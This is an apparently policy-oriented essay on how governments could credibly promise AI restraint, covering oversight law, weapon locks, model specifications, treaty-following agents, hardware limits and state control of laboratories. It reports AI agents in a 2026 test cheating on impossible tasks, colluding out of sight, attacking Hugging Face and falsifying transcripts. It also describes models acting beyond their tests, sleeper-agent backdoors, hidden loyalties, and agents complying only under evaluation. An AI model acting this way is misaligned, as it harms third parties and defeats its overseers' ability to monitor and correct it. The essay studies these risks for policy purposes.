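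- After 180 days, the president can keep the wider committees uninformed by certifying that those circumstances continue.
- If the president gives no advance notice at all, the law requires an explanation "in a timely fashion", and presidents and Congress have disagreed about what that means.

Patell and Guest conclude that most of Congress could remain unaware of a covert action indefinitely. They propose replacing the vague wording on timing with a fixed deadline and abolishing the 180-day exception. They would also require the president to notify the armed services and foreign affairs committees of any covert action that might amount to a use of force.

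These changes would not cover secret military operations in cyberspace, one of the most likely uses of AI against a rival. The covert action law exempts traditional military activities, and in 2018 Congress classed these operations as such. The Pentagon has to notify the defence committees of the most sensitive ones, but only afterwards, within 48 hours.

Being told about a programme also gives much less control than being able to veto it. In 2003, after a restricted briefing on a secret surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice president that he could not evaluate the programme properly because he could not consult his staff or a lawyer. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, and the programme continued.

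The rules for open fighting also leave the president considerable discretion. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, the president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and must end the hostilities within 60 days unless Congress agrees to continue. But the Obama administration argued in 2011 that its air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities", and the first Trump administration argued in 2018 that strikes on Syria were not war in the constitutional sense. Patell and Guest want a narrow law to ensure that the president consults Congress before using force against a foreign state. More ambitious bills would give Congress more authority over the decision, but they would be harder to pass. Congress failed to enact three war powers bills introduced between 2014 and 2023. Patell and Guest also suggest that the government adopt a policy against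 first strikes in a presidential memorandum or the military's standing rules of engagement.

Consultation would restrain a president who meant to break a pledge, and might delay the attack long enough for opponents to organize. It would do far less to restrain an agency that acted without asking the president.

Announcing any of these reforms could alarm the rival it was meant to reassure. If Washington suddenly banned waived programs for AI-derived weapons, Beijing might infer that the Pentagon expected to have some. Patell and Guest warn that this could intensify the competition or even provoke a preventive attack, and they see a similar risk in rewriting the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. They still think restraint is probably worth the risk, because such a reform would be only weak evidence of an overwhelming weapon and might equally point to an ordinary new one. Congress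 could reduce the risk by tightening the rules for all secret weapons programs, not just those involving AI, though the Pentagon would presumably resist that more strongly.

### Locks that work on officers

Reporting rules depend on people telling the truth. Nuclear weapons have a more direct safeguard, the *permissive action link*, a lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. By 1960 the United States had put nuclear weapons on allied aircraft in Europe, sometimes with little more than an American sentry to prevent their use. In June 1962, John F. Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons there. Higher commanders hold the codes and release them with an authorized order. Later versions also disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

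Soldiers have a reason to dislike such locks. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), Feaver described a conflict between wanting nuclear weapons always to work when the president orders it and never to work otherwise. A lock helps prevent unauthorized use, but a lost code or a broken radio link could also block a launch the president had ordered. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had for years set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denies this. If Blair was right, the Air Force had disabled a control that its civilian leaders thought they had.

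Even a perfect lock restrains only people who don't have the code. It can confirm that an order comes from the proper authority, but not that the order is defensive, lawful or consistent with a promise to another country. If the president decides to strike first, the codes go out with the order. Patell and Guest likewise distinguish between an individual officer and the military as a whole, though they take the locks as some evidence that states can credibly lock certain weapons.

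In the example with one independent agency, a perfect lock would raise the chance that the promise holds from 0.72 to 0.80, because the agency could no longer attack without its leaders. It would not raise B any further. That is still a real gain, and rivals can get it too with locks of their own. American officials described the nuclear locks publicly in 1962, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would install them.

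A government could try something similar with AI by encrypting a model's weights so that they ran only on machines with a key from higher authority. But a nuclear weapon stays locked for almost its whole life, whereas an agency would want to use its model every day. Once officers had unlocked the model to translate intercepted messages, they could also ask it to plan an attack, unless the model refused. Anyone who copied the decrypted weights could run the model without the key.

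### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Donald Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a committee of senior officials meant to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, the federal personnel director Scott Kupor, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. The vice president and the defense and Treasury secretaries are also members, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*.

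Trump did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Clayton said it would review existing law and consider what Congress might do, and that he expected oversight to develop through discussion with the industry.

The Force first acted after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. It told developers to report such incidents immediately and repair any harm. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to gain more power over the companies. The Force warned that it would not tolerate delay, but it has announced no penalty. On 15 October it adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology.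 *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) noted that no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting.

Michael is designing the system through which laboratories will report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day three agencies, including the National Security Agency, published separate guidance on incidents in which an AI agent escapes its operator's controls. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the guidance also covers near-misses and asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, but it is voluntary. Even a cooperative developer may report late because it doesn't know what its own system has done. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company did not detect it until late September.

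The Force may therefore help Washington see what its companies are doing, which would help with a promise to restrain development. It does much less to reveal what the agencies are doing. The new reporting system is for incidents at the laboratories, and Michael, who is designing it, holds one of the offices that oversee special access programs. Trump's science advisers are to write a report for the Force that covers "model control and accountability". They could choose to examine what the agencies do with the models they already have, but nobody has announced that they will.

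## Whether restraint can be built into AI systems

An AI model, unlike the lock on a nuclear weapon, can check an order against a treaty, and developers already train models to decline some requests. Several writers have therefore proposed building a government's restraint into its AI systems, so that a rival would not have to trust every president, executive and colonel who might use them.

### Obeying a pledge and refusing to break it

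A rival would want to know whether an AI system will keep a pledge that its government means to keep, which depends on how well the government controls the system. A system told to leave foreign power stations alone must do so even when attacking one would help it finish another task. The rival would also want to know whether the system would refuse if the government ordered it to break the pledge. That requires a limit on the government's control, because a perfectly obedient system would carry out the attack. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note more generally in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning AI agents with the people they serve does not prevent conflict when those people's interests diverge.

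The two requirements are in tension. A refusal protects the rival only if the government cannot easily override it. But researchers rely on being able to correct a model's aims, retrain it or shut it down if it goes wrong, and they call a model that accepts this *corrigible*. A model that declined an order to attack but still let its operators switch it off would be safer than one that resisted changes to its settings. Its refusal might well stop an attack that had to begin within the hour, but a government with a few weeks to spare could retrain or replace the model, so the rival would mainly gain time.

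The earlier example can show how much a rival, B, should care about each. B trusted A's leaders to keep a promise of use restraint with probability 0.8. Let c be the chance that the AI system never breaks the promise on its own, and r the chance that it refuses if the leaders order a breach. The promise then holds with probability c × (0.8 + 0.2r). A perfectly obedient system (c = 1, r = 0) leaves B at 0.80. A system that never broke the promise on its own and refused four times in five (c = 1, r = 0.8) would raise this to 0.96, as much as the irreplaceable firm did. But if the training that taught it to refuse also made it less predictable, and c fell to 0.8, B would end up at 0.77, which is worse than with the obedient system. If B needed 0.9, even a system that always refused would not be enough if c were below 0.9.

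Governments control human subordinates largely through rewards, supervision and punishment. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that these methods will work well on AI agents, because people cannot interpret the agents' decisions and the agents act at enormous speed and scale. If he is right, a government would have to rely mainly on how the developer trains the model and on the technical barriers around it.

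### What the incidents of 2026 say about control

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of AI agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given them looked for ways to cheat, came across one another and began to cooperate. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board OpenAI had not authorized (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

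They seem to have aimed mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents joined in even though they recognized in their written reasoning that the attack lay outside their assigned tasks. Some risked failing those tasks to gather information for the group, and one agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, which would make it harder to settle a dispute between governments by reading the logs.

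The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, but METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where the text notes otherwise. The inquiry did not cover a later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The exact counts may therefore be wrong, but there is little doubt about the scale.

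Nobody in Washington or at OpenAI ordered this attack. Had the target been a Chinese company, Beijing would have seen hundreds of American agents working together for days, and a truthful explanation would have sounded like an excuse. In this case of involuntary defection, software took the place of the disobedient company or regiment. The incident also undermines any hope that many copies of a model would check one another independently. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, and they came from more than one model, yet hundreds ended up working on the same project.

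Still, the agents' job was to break into software, and they were trying to score well on a test, so the episode is better evidence of how hard it is to contain models during research than of how the same models would behave in a government office. In a much less serious case, one of Anthropic's models also reached a real website during a test and submitted visa applications to the State Department.

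The UK AI Security Institute wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are getting harder for people to oversee.

### Stopping a system that has started

OpenAI slowed down in response to the July attack. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August on the day OpenAI announced its first pause, cites the attack and early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the company's "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also moving resources into safety. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company would like these to become full *safety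 cases*, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, but it calls that an aspiration for now.

The more concrete changes came in November. Besides the system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds, OpenAI described training models without internet access and automatically stopping a job if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

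Thirty-five seconds is very short compared with an attack that lasted days, but it is measured from when somebody gives the instruction. Somebody must first notice the problem, and Anthropic took about two months to notice its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. The system also covers only the jobs that OpenAI runs, so it could not stop a copy of the model on an agency's or a thief's computers.

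Within those limits, a halt system could make a pledge somewhat safer. If Beijing used the new incident channel to report an attack by a runaway American system, Washington could ask the developer to stop the job and show within minutes that it had not wanted the attack. How far the system restrains Washington depends on who controls the switch. A developer that ran the model for the government could use the switch to veto government actions, much as SpaceX could with Starlink. An agency with its own copy of the model and switch would have better control of the model without being restrained.

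### Writing respect for sovereignty into a model

Patell and Guest distinguish between guaranteeing that AI systems lack the *capabilities* needed to destroy another state's independence and guaranteeing that they lack the *propensity* to use them, even when an operator asks them to. They call either one a *foreclosure guarantee*, because it would take an option away from the government instead of making it less attractive.

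Their most practical proposal is to shape a model's propensities by training it to refuse to help violate other countries' sovereignty. Developers already publish *model specifications*, documents that set out how a model should behave, and train their models to follow them. They often do this by having people rate the model's answers and rewarding the model for the kind they prefer. The United States promised to respect other countries' sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China. A developer could add that principle to its specification and train the model to follow it.

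The government could then make the principle harder to remove. Patell and Guest suggest a public process for changing the specification, audits whenever anyone removes a guarantee, and strict limits on who may use a model without that guarantee. An official who wanted an unrestricted model would have to ask for one and leave a record, which would at least make getting one harder and somewhat embarrassing.

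Ordinary espionage is difficult to address in a specification. Stealing a foreign ministry's emails arguably violates that country's sovereignty, but intelligence services do it constantly. Agencies will demand an exemption from any rule that forbids such work, while a rule that permits it may let the model help map the networks that an attack would later disable. A model also relies on its operator for most of its information about the world, so an officer might get its help with a first strike by telling it that the other side had already attacked.

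The main problem, however, is that anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply retrain it. In 2023, researchers undid the safety training of a large open-weight model for less than $200, and a government could do the same without telling anyone. A specification therefore restrains a government mostly while the developer keeps the weights and runs the model. The US government spent much of 2026 trying to reduce developers' control, demanding "any lawful use" from its suppliers and persuading an appeals court that a developer's influence over its models was a security risk.

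B could learn something about A's intentions even from a specification that A's government could evade. If the American armed forces ran their models under a public rule on sovereignty for years, and complained about it, B might reasonably conclude that the rule reflected a real policy. But the rule would not reduce A's powers.

### Agents that follow the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of loyal AI agent. *AI henchmen* serve their principal and break the law whenever this helps and seems likely to go undetected. A *law-following* agent is also loyal, but refuses illegal orders. Current models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so a developer would train the agent to obey the law in general, without having to translate statutes into code. In a difficult case, the agent could look up a statute or consult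 a lawyer.

O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights, and would concentrate on important laws such as the criminal code and the constitution. They think the case for these duties is strongest in government, where officials are often immune from lawsuits and where punishment afterwards is a weak deterrent. In such settings, they favour requiring anyone who wants to deploy an agent to show first that it follows the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, would have the government verify that the agent obeys the law even when someone instructs it not to.

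A law-following model protects a foreign rival only to the extent that domestic law does. Such a model might have refused to join General Lavelle's unauthorized bombing. It would be much less likely to refuse a president who claimed, as recent ones have, that a short attack did not count as "hostilities" and needed no vote in Congress. It would also satisfy the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause. If Congress turned a pledge into a statute, the same model would become a real obstacle to breaking it, so the proposal makes legislation more valuable to a rival.

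Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, remove the dependence on domestic law. Two or more states would agree on a text, which the proposal calls an *AI-guiding treaty*, and each would deploy only agents designed to refuse actions that breach it. Before accepting a goal or taking a step towards it, an agent would work through a series of checks:

- It would look for treaty provisions that the action might breach.
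- It would compare the plausible readings of those provisions, and consult other rules or the rulings of an agreed tribunal if the text was unclear.
- It would estimate how likely the action was to be a breach, and refuse if the risk exceeded a level that the treaty set.

Because models can handle very long documents, the treaty could be far more detailed than usual. It might name individual military bases or undersea cables, or contain rules that take effect only if a particular technology appears.

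Maas and Olasunkanmi also explain why a government might want treaty-following agents even if it meant to keep its word. A henchman could break a treaty for its government's benefit without being ordered to. Foreign states could not tell this from a deliberate breach and might assume it was one, so a state that relied on henchmen would find it harder to convince them that its promises were honest. If treaty-following agents worked, they would remove that suspicion with less need for intrusive inspections.

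There has to be an agreed text, but it need not be legally binding. The Shenzhen understanding would give an agent very little guidance, because Bessent worded it in two ways and the official Chinese account omits it.

Maas and Olasunkanmi's framework also has gaps. It covers only agents that states deploy, so a company could still do what the treaty forbids. If the treaty covers only some departments, a government could give the work to one that isn't covered. The framework is therefore much better suited to restraint in how states use AI than to a promise about what private laboratories will train.

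Lack of legal skill is probably not the greatest obstacle. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a leading international law contest for students, and the judges gave them average to superior marks, some nearly perfect, though they thought the legal analysis was weaker than the organization. A model that can apply a treaty well can also find ways around it. Training often rewards models for telling users what they want to hear, and a government user may want to hear that an operation is legal. The reasoning a model writes down may also differ from the process that produced its answer.

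Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds the legal side of the original proposal coherent but worries that agents may behave lawfully under evaluation and stop when oversight weakens. Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge the same difficulty in telling a genuine treaty-follower from a henchman that imitates one. They consider today's agents too unreliable for immediate use and write about more capable ones they expect fairly soon. Greater capability would make agents better at legal reasoning but also at imitating compliance. Training makes an agent follow a treaty, so whoever has the weights can also train it to stop.

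### Limits in the chips

A limit in the hardware would survive retraining, because nobody can copy or rewrite a chip the way they can a file. The leading proposal, *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, would put a secure processor beside the AI chip, inside a case that reveals or resists tampering. The processor would let the chip run only work that met agreed rules. These might cap the size of a training run or require a model to pass certain tests before large numbers of chips would run it. Patell and Guest consider this as a way to keep AI systems from acquiring especially threatening capabilities while letting them advance in other areas. They cite an estimate that the technology might need several more years of work.

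Older chips without the mechanism would remain in use for some time. Training needs so many chips that a country might have to use the new ones, but running a finished model takes only a few, and a government could keep a stock of unrestricted chips for that.

A deeper difficulty is deciding which capabilities to block. Patell and Guest point out that dangerous abilities tend to emerge as a model becomes more capable overall, so a developer would have to remove them deliberately. Even a model with no knowledge of weapons could still excel at physics or engineering. A military laboratory could use it to develop better sensors, materials and guidance systems, then build the weapon without the model's help. Restraints built into the model would not limit how the finished weapon was used.

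To close this route, the chips would have to block much of the research that makes advanced AI valuable, including work on medicine and energy. A state that accepted this would in effect be promising development restraint. Hardware limits may therefore be more useful for enforcing an agreed ceiling on training than for letting a state build very capable systems and guarantee that they won't be used to develop weapons.

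### Weapons that can only defend

If AI research will produce new weapons anyway, a government could try to build restraint into the weapons. The engineer Eric Drexler suggested in 1987 that technology might permit *active shields*, weapons that work only against an attacker. An active shield would stay locked unless its sensors detected an attack. A simpler version restricts where a weapon can go. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman missile that has the range to reach a rival's territory but disables itself on entering the rival's airspace.

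Such weapons would reassure B only if they made up most of A's arsenal, because A could otherwise attack with the rest. They would also have to resist deception from both sides. A might feed its own weapons false evidence of an attack to unlock them, while B might hide a real attack to keep them locked. Patell and Guest note that each state would argue for the trigger conditions it secretly knew how to fake. A geographical limit is easier to agree on because the weapon only has to determine its own location. But such a limit does little to prevent attacks through computer networks, where location matters much less.

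A purely defensive weapon can also help an aggressor. If A could shoot down every missile B fired in return, A could strike first with ordinary bombers and expect to survive. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972 partly for this reason. B would have to look at A's forces as a whole, and might fear a defensive system that never fired first more than the missiles it replaced.

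Patell and Guest also describe a reversed mechanism, *automatic degradation*, which would lock or destroy some of the attacker's own assets after a first strike, for instance by cutting the power to military data centres. The United Nations used a similar design for sanctions in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which a complaint of serious non-compliance would restore the sanctions unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Here too a false signal could be disastrous, since B might trigger the mechanism to disarm A just before attacking. The proposal would require a government to hand over control of its own defences, which no great power seems close to accepting, and Patell and Guest regard it as speculative.

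### Systems that build their successors

Any of these limits could disappear with the next generation of technology. A could replace its active shields with unrestricted weapons, or train a new model on a specification that no longer mentioned sovereignty. Since AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, a model that would never attack B might still help build a successor without that restraint.

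Patell and Guest consider passing the limit down by having each system refuse to help create any successor that lacks the limit or the duty to pass it on. This could considerably hinder a laboratory that could no longer build competitive models without AI help. But the laboratory could use an older, unrestricted model or remove the limit from a copy, and nobody yet knows how to make a trait persist reliably through many generations of models.

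Small chances of failure would add up. If each new generation kept the limit with probability 0.9, the chance that it survived four generations would be 0.66, just under the two thirds that B originally needed. Leading developers release models several times a year, so four generations may pass quickly. If the limit usually fails because the method is unsound, it will probably fail early or not at all, and the chance of surviving all four will be higher than 0.66. B may also need A's systems to stay restricted only until it expects to catch up, say in three years, or to find another way of protecting itself.

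The conflict between control and refusal is sharpest for a system that protects its limits through every new generation. It would have to resist its makers' attempts to change its aims, including attempts to correct a dangerous mistake. Patell and Guest add that the same technique could preserve a badly chosen or malicious principle as easily as respect for sovereignty. A cautious government would want to keep the power to revise its systems, and B would know that it had kept that power.

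### Hidden loyalties

Everything so far assumes that an AI system is what it appears to be. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn that a system could have a *hidden loyalty*, appearing to serve its official users while secretly advancing somebody else's interests. A company executive, a few engineers or an official with access to the process might plant one during training, and so might a foreign intelligence service that had broken into the laboratory. Davidson and colleagues worry mainly about people who want to seize power in their own country, but a hidden loyalty could also undermine a government's promise to another country.

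The damage would depend on whom the system served. If it were secretly loyal to the president, it could refuse to violate sovereignty in every test and drop the refusal when the president asked. A loyalty to the developer would let the firm influence military operations without the government's knowledge. A third country that planted a loyalty might use A's own systems to attack B and leave A and B blaming each other. Even B might be tempted to plant one, since it could then rely on A's systems instead of A's promises. A would have good reason to suspect B of trying. A loyalty successfully planted once would affect every copy of the model, across all the agencies that used it.

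Behaviour planted in an AI model can be hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training afterwards did not reliably remove the behaviour. But investigators with enough access can sometimes find a hidden aim. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to have one and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed.

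A trait can pass from one model to another through training data that looks harmless, so screening the data may not stop it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers, and it came to prefer owls too, although the data contained no visible reference to them. The effect did not appear when the two models came from different base models. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that treaty-following agents might pick up one another's biases in this way.

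Making a model loyal to a person may be much harder than giving it a favourite animal, since the model would have to recognize that person's interests in many situations and hide what it was doing. The experiment is a good reason not to rely on data screening alone, but it is only weak evidence that anyone could plant a sophisticated loyalty today.

An imperfect audit could still be very useful. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A's system has a hidden loyalty, and that an audit catches three quarters of such cases and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, B's suspicion should fall to about 2.7%. But someone who could practise against the audit beforehand might lower its detection rate to one in five, and a clean result would then reduce B's suspicion only to about 8%. Auditors therefore have reason to keep some methods secret from the developer, and B has reason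 to want auditors who do not work for A.

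## The case that state control makes promises more credible

A rival that cannot rely on the machines has to rely on whoever commands them, and it would rather deal with one commander than with several competing companies. Some people therefore think a government that wants others to believe its pledges should first take control of its AI developers. The argument runs as follows:

1. A rival needs one party that can answer for a country's whole AI programme.
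2. Competition gives each private developer a reason to go on, even when all of them would be better off stopping.
3. A state that commands the work can stop it, admit foreign inspectors and guard the model weights.
4. The signature of such a state is therefore worth more than that of a state that can only ask its companies to comply.

### One address for the whole programme

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) comes closest to stating the first premise. It proposes gathering the largest training runs into one project and making that project the main site for arms-control monitoring. As the project's computers grew with each generation, a participant would find it harder to hide a secret project of similar size. A rival would also know where to send inspectors and whom to blame.

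The second premise has more supporters. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used it in *IV. The Project* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought the United States might need to give up some of its lead to solve safety problems, but that commercial competition could push every laboratory to keep racing. Belfield adds that companies answer to shareholders, may run short of cash and would not themselves suffer all the harm they risk causing. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that the market made both companies much like the existing technology giants, although their founders had set out to be more responsible.

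The third premise contains three separate claims, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. A single chain of command could order a halt, but Aschenbrenner's own example shows why it might not. He imagines officials who are considering a three-month delay because safety tests look ambiguous. They then learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead, which gives them a new reason not to delay.

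State control has a clearer advantage in admitting inspectors. Koplow, in *Arms Control Inspection* (1988), concluded that the Constitution's protection against searches would require a warrant for some treaty inspections in the United States and rule out others altogether. Carnahan, in *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution* (1991), thought it inevitable that some American owner would eventually turn away chemical weapons inspectors, perhaps to hide an unrelated crime or out of dislike of arms control. The federal government has no such rights against itself. Stockton, Tanzman and Kellman, in *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution* (1992), a study for the Pentagon, explained that the government can open its own facilities to foreigners without a warrant.

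*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory, and Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could protect its model weights from a determined state. But government secrecy has also failed. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb while working on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built it.

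Whether Beijing benefits from Washington securing its weights also depends on who would otherwise steal them. Both governments benefit if Washington keeps them from terrorists and third countries, because fewer actors then have them, but keeping them from Beijing protects the lead that Beijing fears.

Most of these writers want state control for reasons that have little to do with gaining a rival's trust. *America's Superintelligence Project* focuses on espionage and sabotage, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) aims to reduce the dangers of a project under direct government control. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to beat the authoritarian powers and then, if necessary, enforce a ban on the spread of the most capable AI. His argument would give a Chinese official little reassurance. Belfield does care about reassuring adversaries, but does not think a purely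 national project would reassure them.

### A national project

Aschenbrenner expected the laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with the cloud computing companies and the Pentagon, rather than be seized by the government. He also expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He predicted that this would be under way at some point between late 2026 and 2028. At the end of 2026 the leading laboratories were still separate, competing companies.

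With a national project, a president could promise that the country would start no training run above an agreed size, or would pause for six months, and could carry out the promise with one order, which no president can do now. But the promise would cover the whole country only if the project included every capable laboratory. If private projects continued alongside it, the national project would just add another developer that could break the pledge.

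Belfield suggests a way to bring the others in without forbidding them to train models. Chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the central project first, and to everyone else once the project had moved on to the next generation. Eventually, they might sell those chips only to the project. Private developers could still build smaller models. The method works only as long as the most capable models need enormous numbers of the newest chips. Belfield acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

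Belfield also compared private, national and allied projects on seven qualities, five of which bear on a pledge. A rank of 1 is the best:

| | Private firms | National project | Allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Avoids a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These are one author's judgements. Belfield wants a single site for arms control but still ranks a national project below private firms on peacefulness, because other states may expect the government to turn the project against them. A state that could not win the race would have to submit, negotiate or try coercion, possibly through cyberattacks, a blockade or the threat of air strikes. So a takeover might make a rival trust the government's word more but also give it more to fear.

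A rival would also have time to act on that fear. Albert Einstein wrote to Franklin Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb in 1939, but the full American effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner recalls that in between, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months to receive about $6,000 for his research. If a takeover of the AI laboratories were nearly as slow, a rival could watch it happen and consider attacking before it was complete. A programme gathered at one site would also be an easier target. Washington could reduce the alarm by announcing limits and inviting inspectors on the day it announced the takeover, but it would be making promises about laboratories it did not yet control.

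### A partnership with allies and companies

Belfield prefers a project led by the United States together with allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. The closest model is the F-35 fighter aircraft, which an American company builds and several allied governments helped to pay for. Belfield thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable.

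A partnership of this kind could promise to give notice of training runs. Its members would have to tell one another when a run would begin, how long it would last, how much computing power it would need and what data it would use. Washington could pass some of this to Beijing, along with edited versions of the risk assessments. The partnership's promise not to launch a surprise attack would also be more believable, because an American president would find it hard to win over several governments and companies in secret.

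That last advantage comes from dividing control rather than concentrating it. It is also smaller than it looks, because Belfield expects the United States to keep the final decision. The allies would be consulted and could leave, but leaving after an attack had begun would not protect anyone. Elsewhere, as part of a proposed agreement on chip exports, Belfield describes a stronger arrangement in which chips would start a large training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic key. If the allies held such keys, they could veto training, but not what Washington did with a finished model. The whole scheme ranks last for feasibility, and the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

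### Public ownership

Schneier and Sanders would have the government take over OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors gave up on them. Congress would then oversee their research as it oversees the national laboratories, and their data centres would run like water or electricity utilities. Schneier and Sanders want models that serve the public instead of advertisers and shareholders, and their case does not depend on what any foreign government would think.

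Schneier and Sanders's plan would still let Washington make some new promises, such as capping the two companies' training, and point to public budgets and hearings as evidence that it had kept them. But Google and the other private developers would remain outside the cap. The plan would also bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service and let anyone who objected go elsewhere. Many would presumably go to the remaining private laboratories, and the government would then own the companies but no longer employ the people most able to break its pledge.

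Taking a stake in a company is a milder option. Kalash (2026) writes in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of the company. Kalash would put any such stake in a separate fund with few or no voting rights, so that officials could not use it to direct what models say, and warns that a state may be reluctant to investigate a company it partly owns. A stake without votes adds nothing to a government's power to keep a pledge, but it gives the government a financial interest in continued training.

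### The monopoly on nuclear weapons

The United States has put a whole technology under government control once before. Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of the country's *fissile material*, the plutonium and enriched uranium that bombs require. Private companies could not make weapons or own fissile material, nor could they own the plants that produced it, except for small research facilities. The Commission could make bombs only to the extent that the president directed, and it needed his consent again at least once a year. Congress let companies build and run power reactors under licence from 1954 and own the fuel from 1964, but the government kept control of weapons.

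The Act satisfied the first premise. On 31 October 1958 the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons, in an informal moratorium with Britain and the Soviet Union. The Soviet government did not have to worry that an American company would keep testing on its own. The moratorium lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing within days of announcing that it would. The Soviet government controlled its weapons programme at least as firmly as the American government controlled its own. That control prevented involuntary defection but not a deliberate change of policy.

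The monopoly also did not make the US government want restraint. The American stockpile grew from nine bombs in 1946 to more than 31,000 in 1967, and the first treaty to limit testing did not come until 1963.

Even this monopoly depended on contractors. General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. In March 1948 the government needed a court injunction to prevent a strike at the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee. An AI project would depend at least as heavily on its staff.

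As with China's laboratories, that dependence is a much bigger obstacle for a government that wants to build than for one that has promised to stop. Staff who leave threaten a pledge to restrain development only if they can continue the work elsewhere. Under the 1946 Act they could not, because nobody in the country except the government could own plutonium. A takeover of the AI laboratories would need an equivalent restriction, most obviously control over advanced chips, as in Belfield's plan.

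Congress also acted before there was a private bomb industry to buy, whereas Belfield estimates that buying today's AI companies would cost trillions of dollars.

### Soviet inspectors in Utah

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows what a government can promise when a private company does part of the work. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In the first two months of inspections, the two sides counted 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items covered by the treaty, according to the official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. By the deadline in June 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

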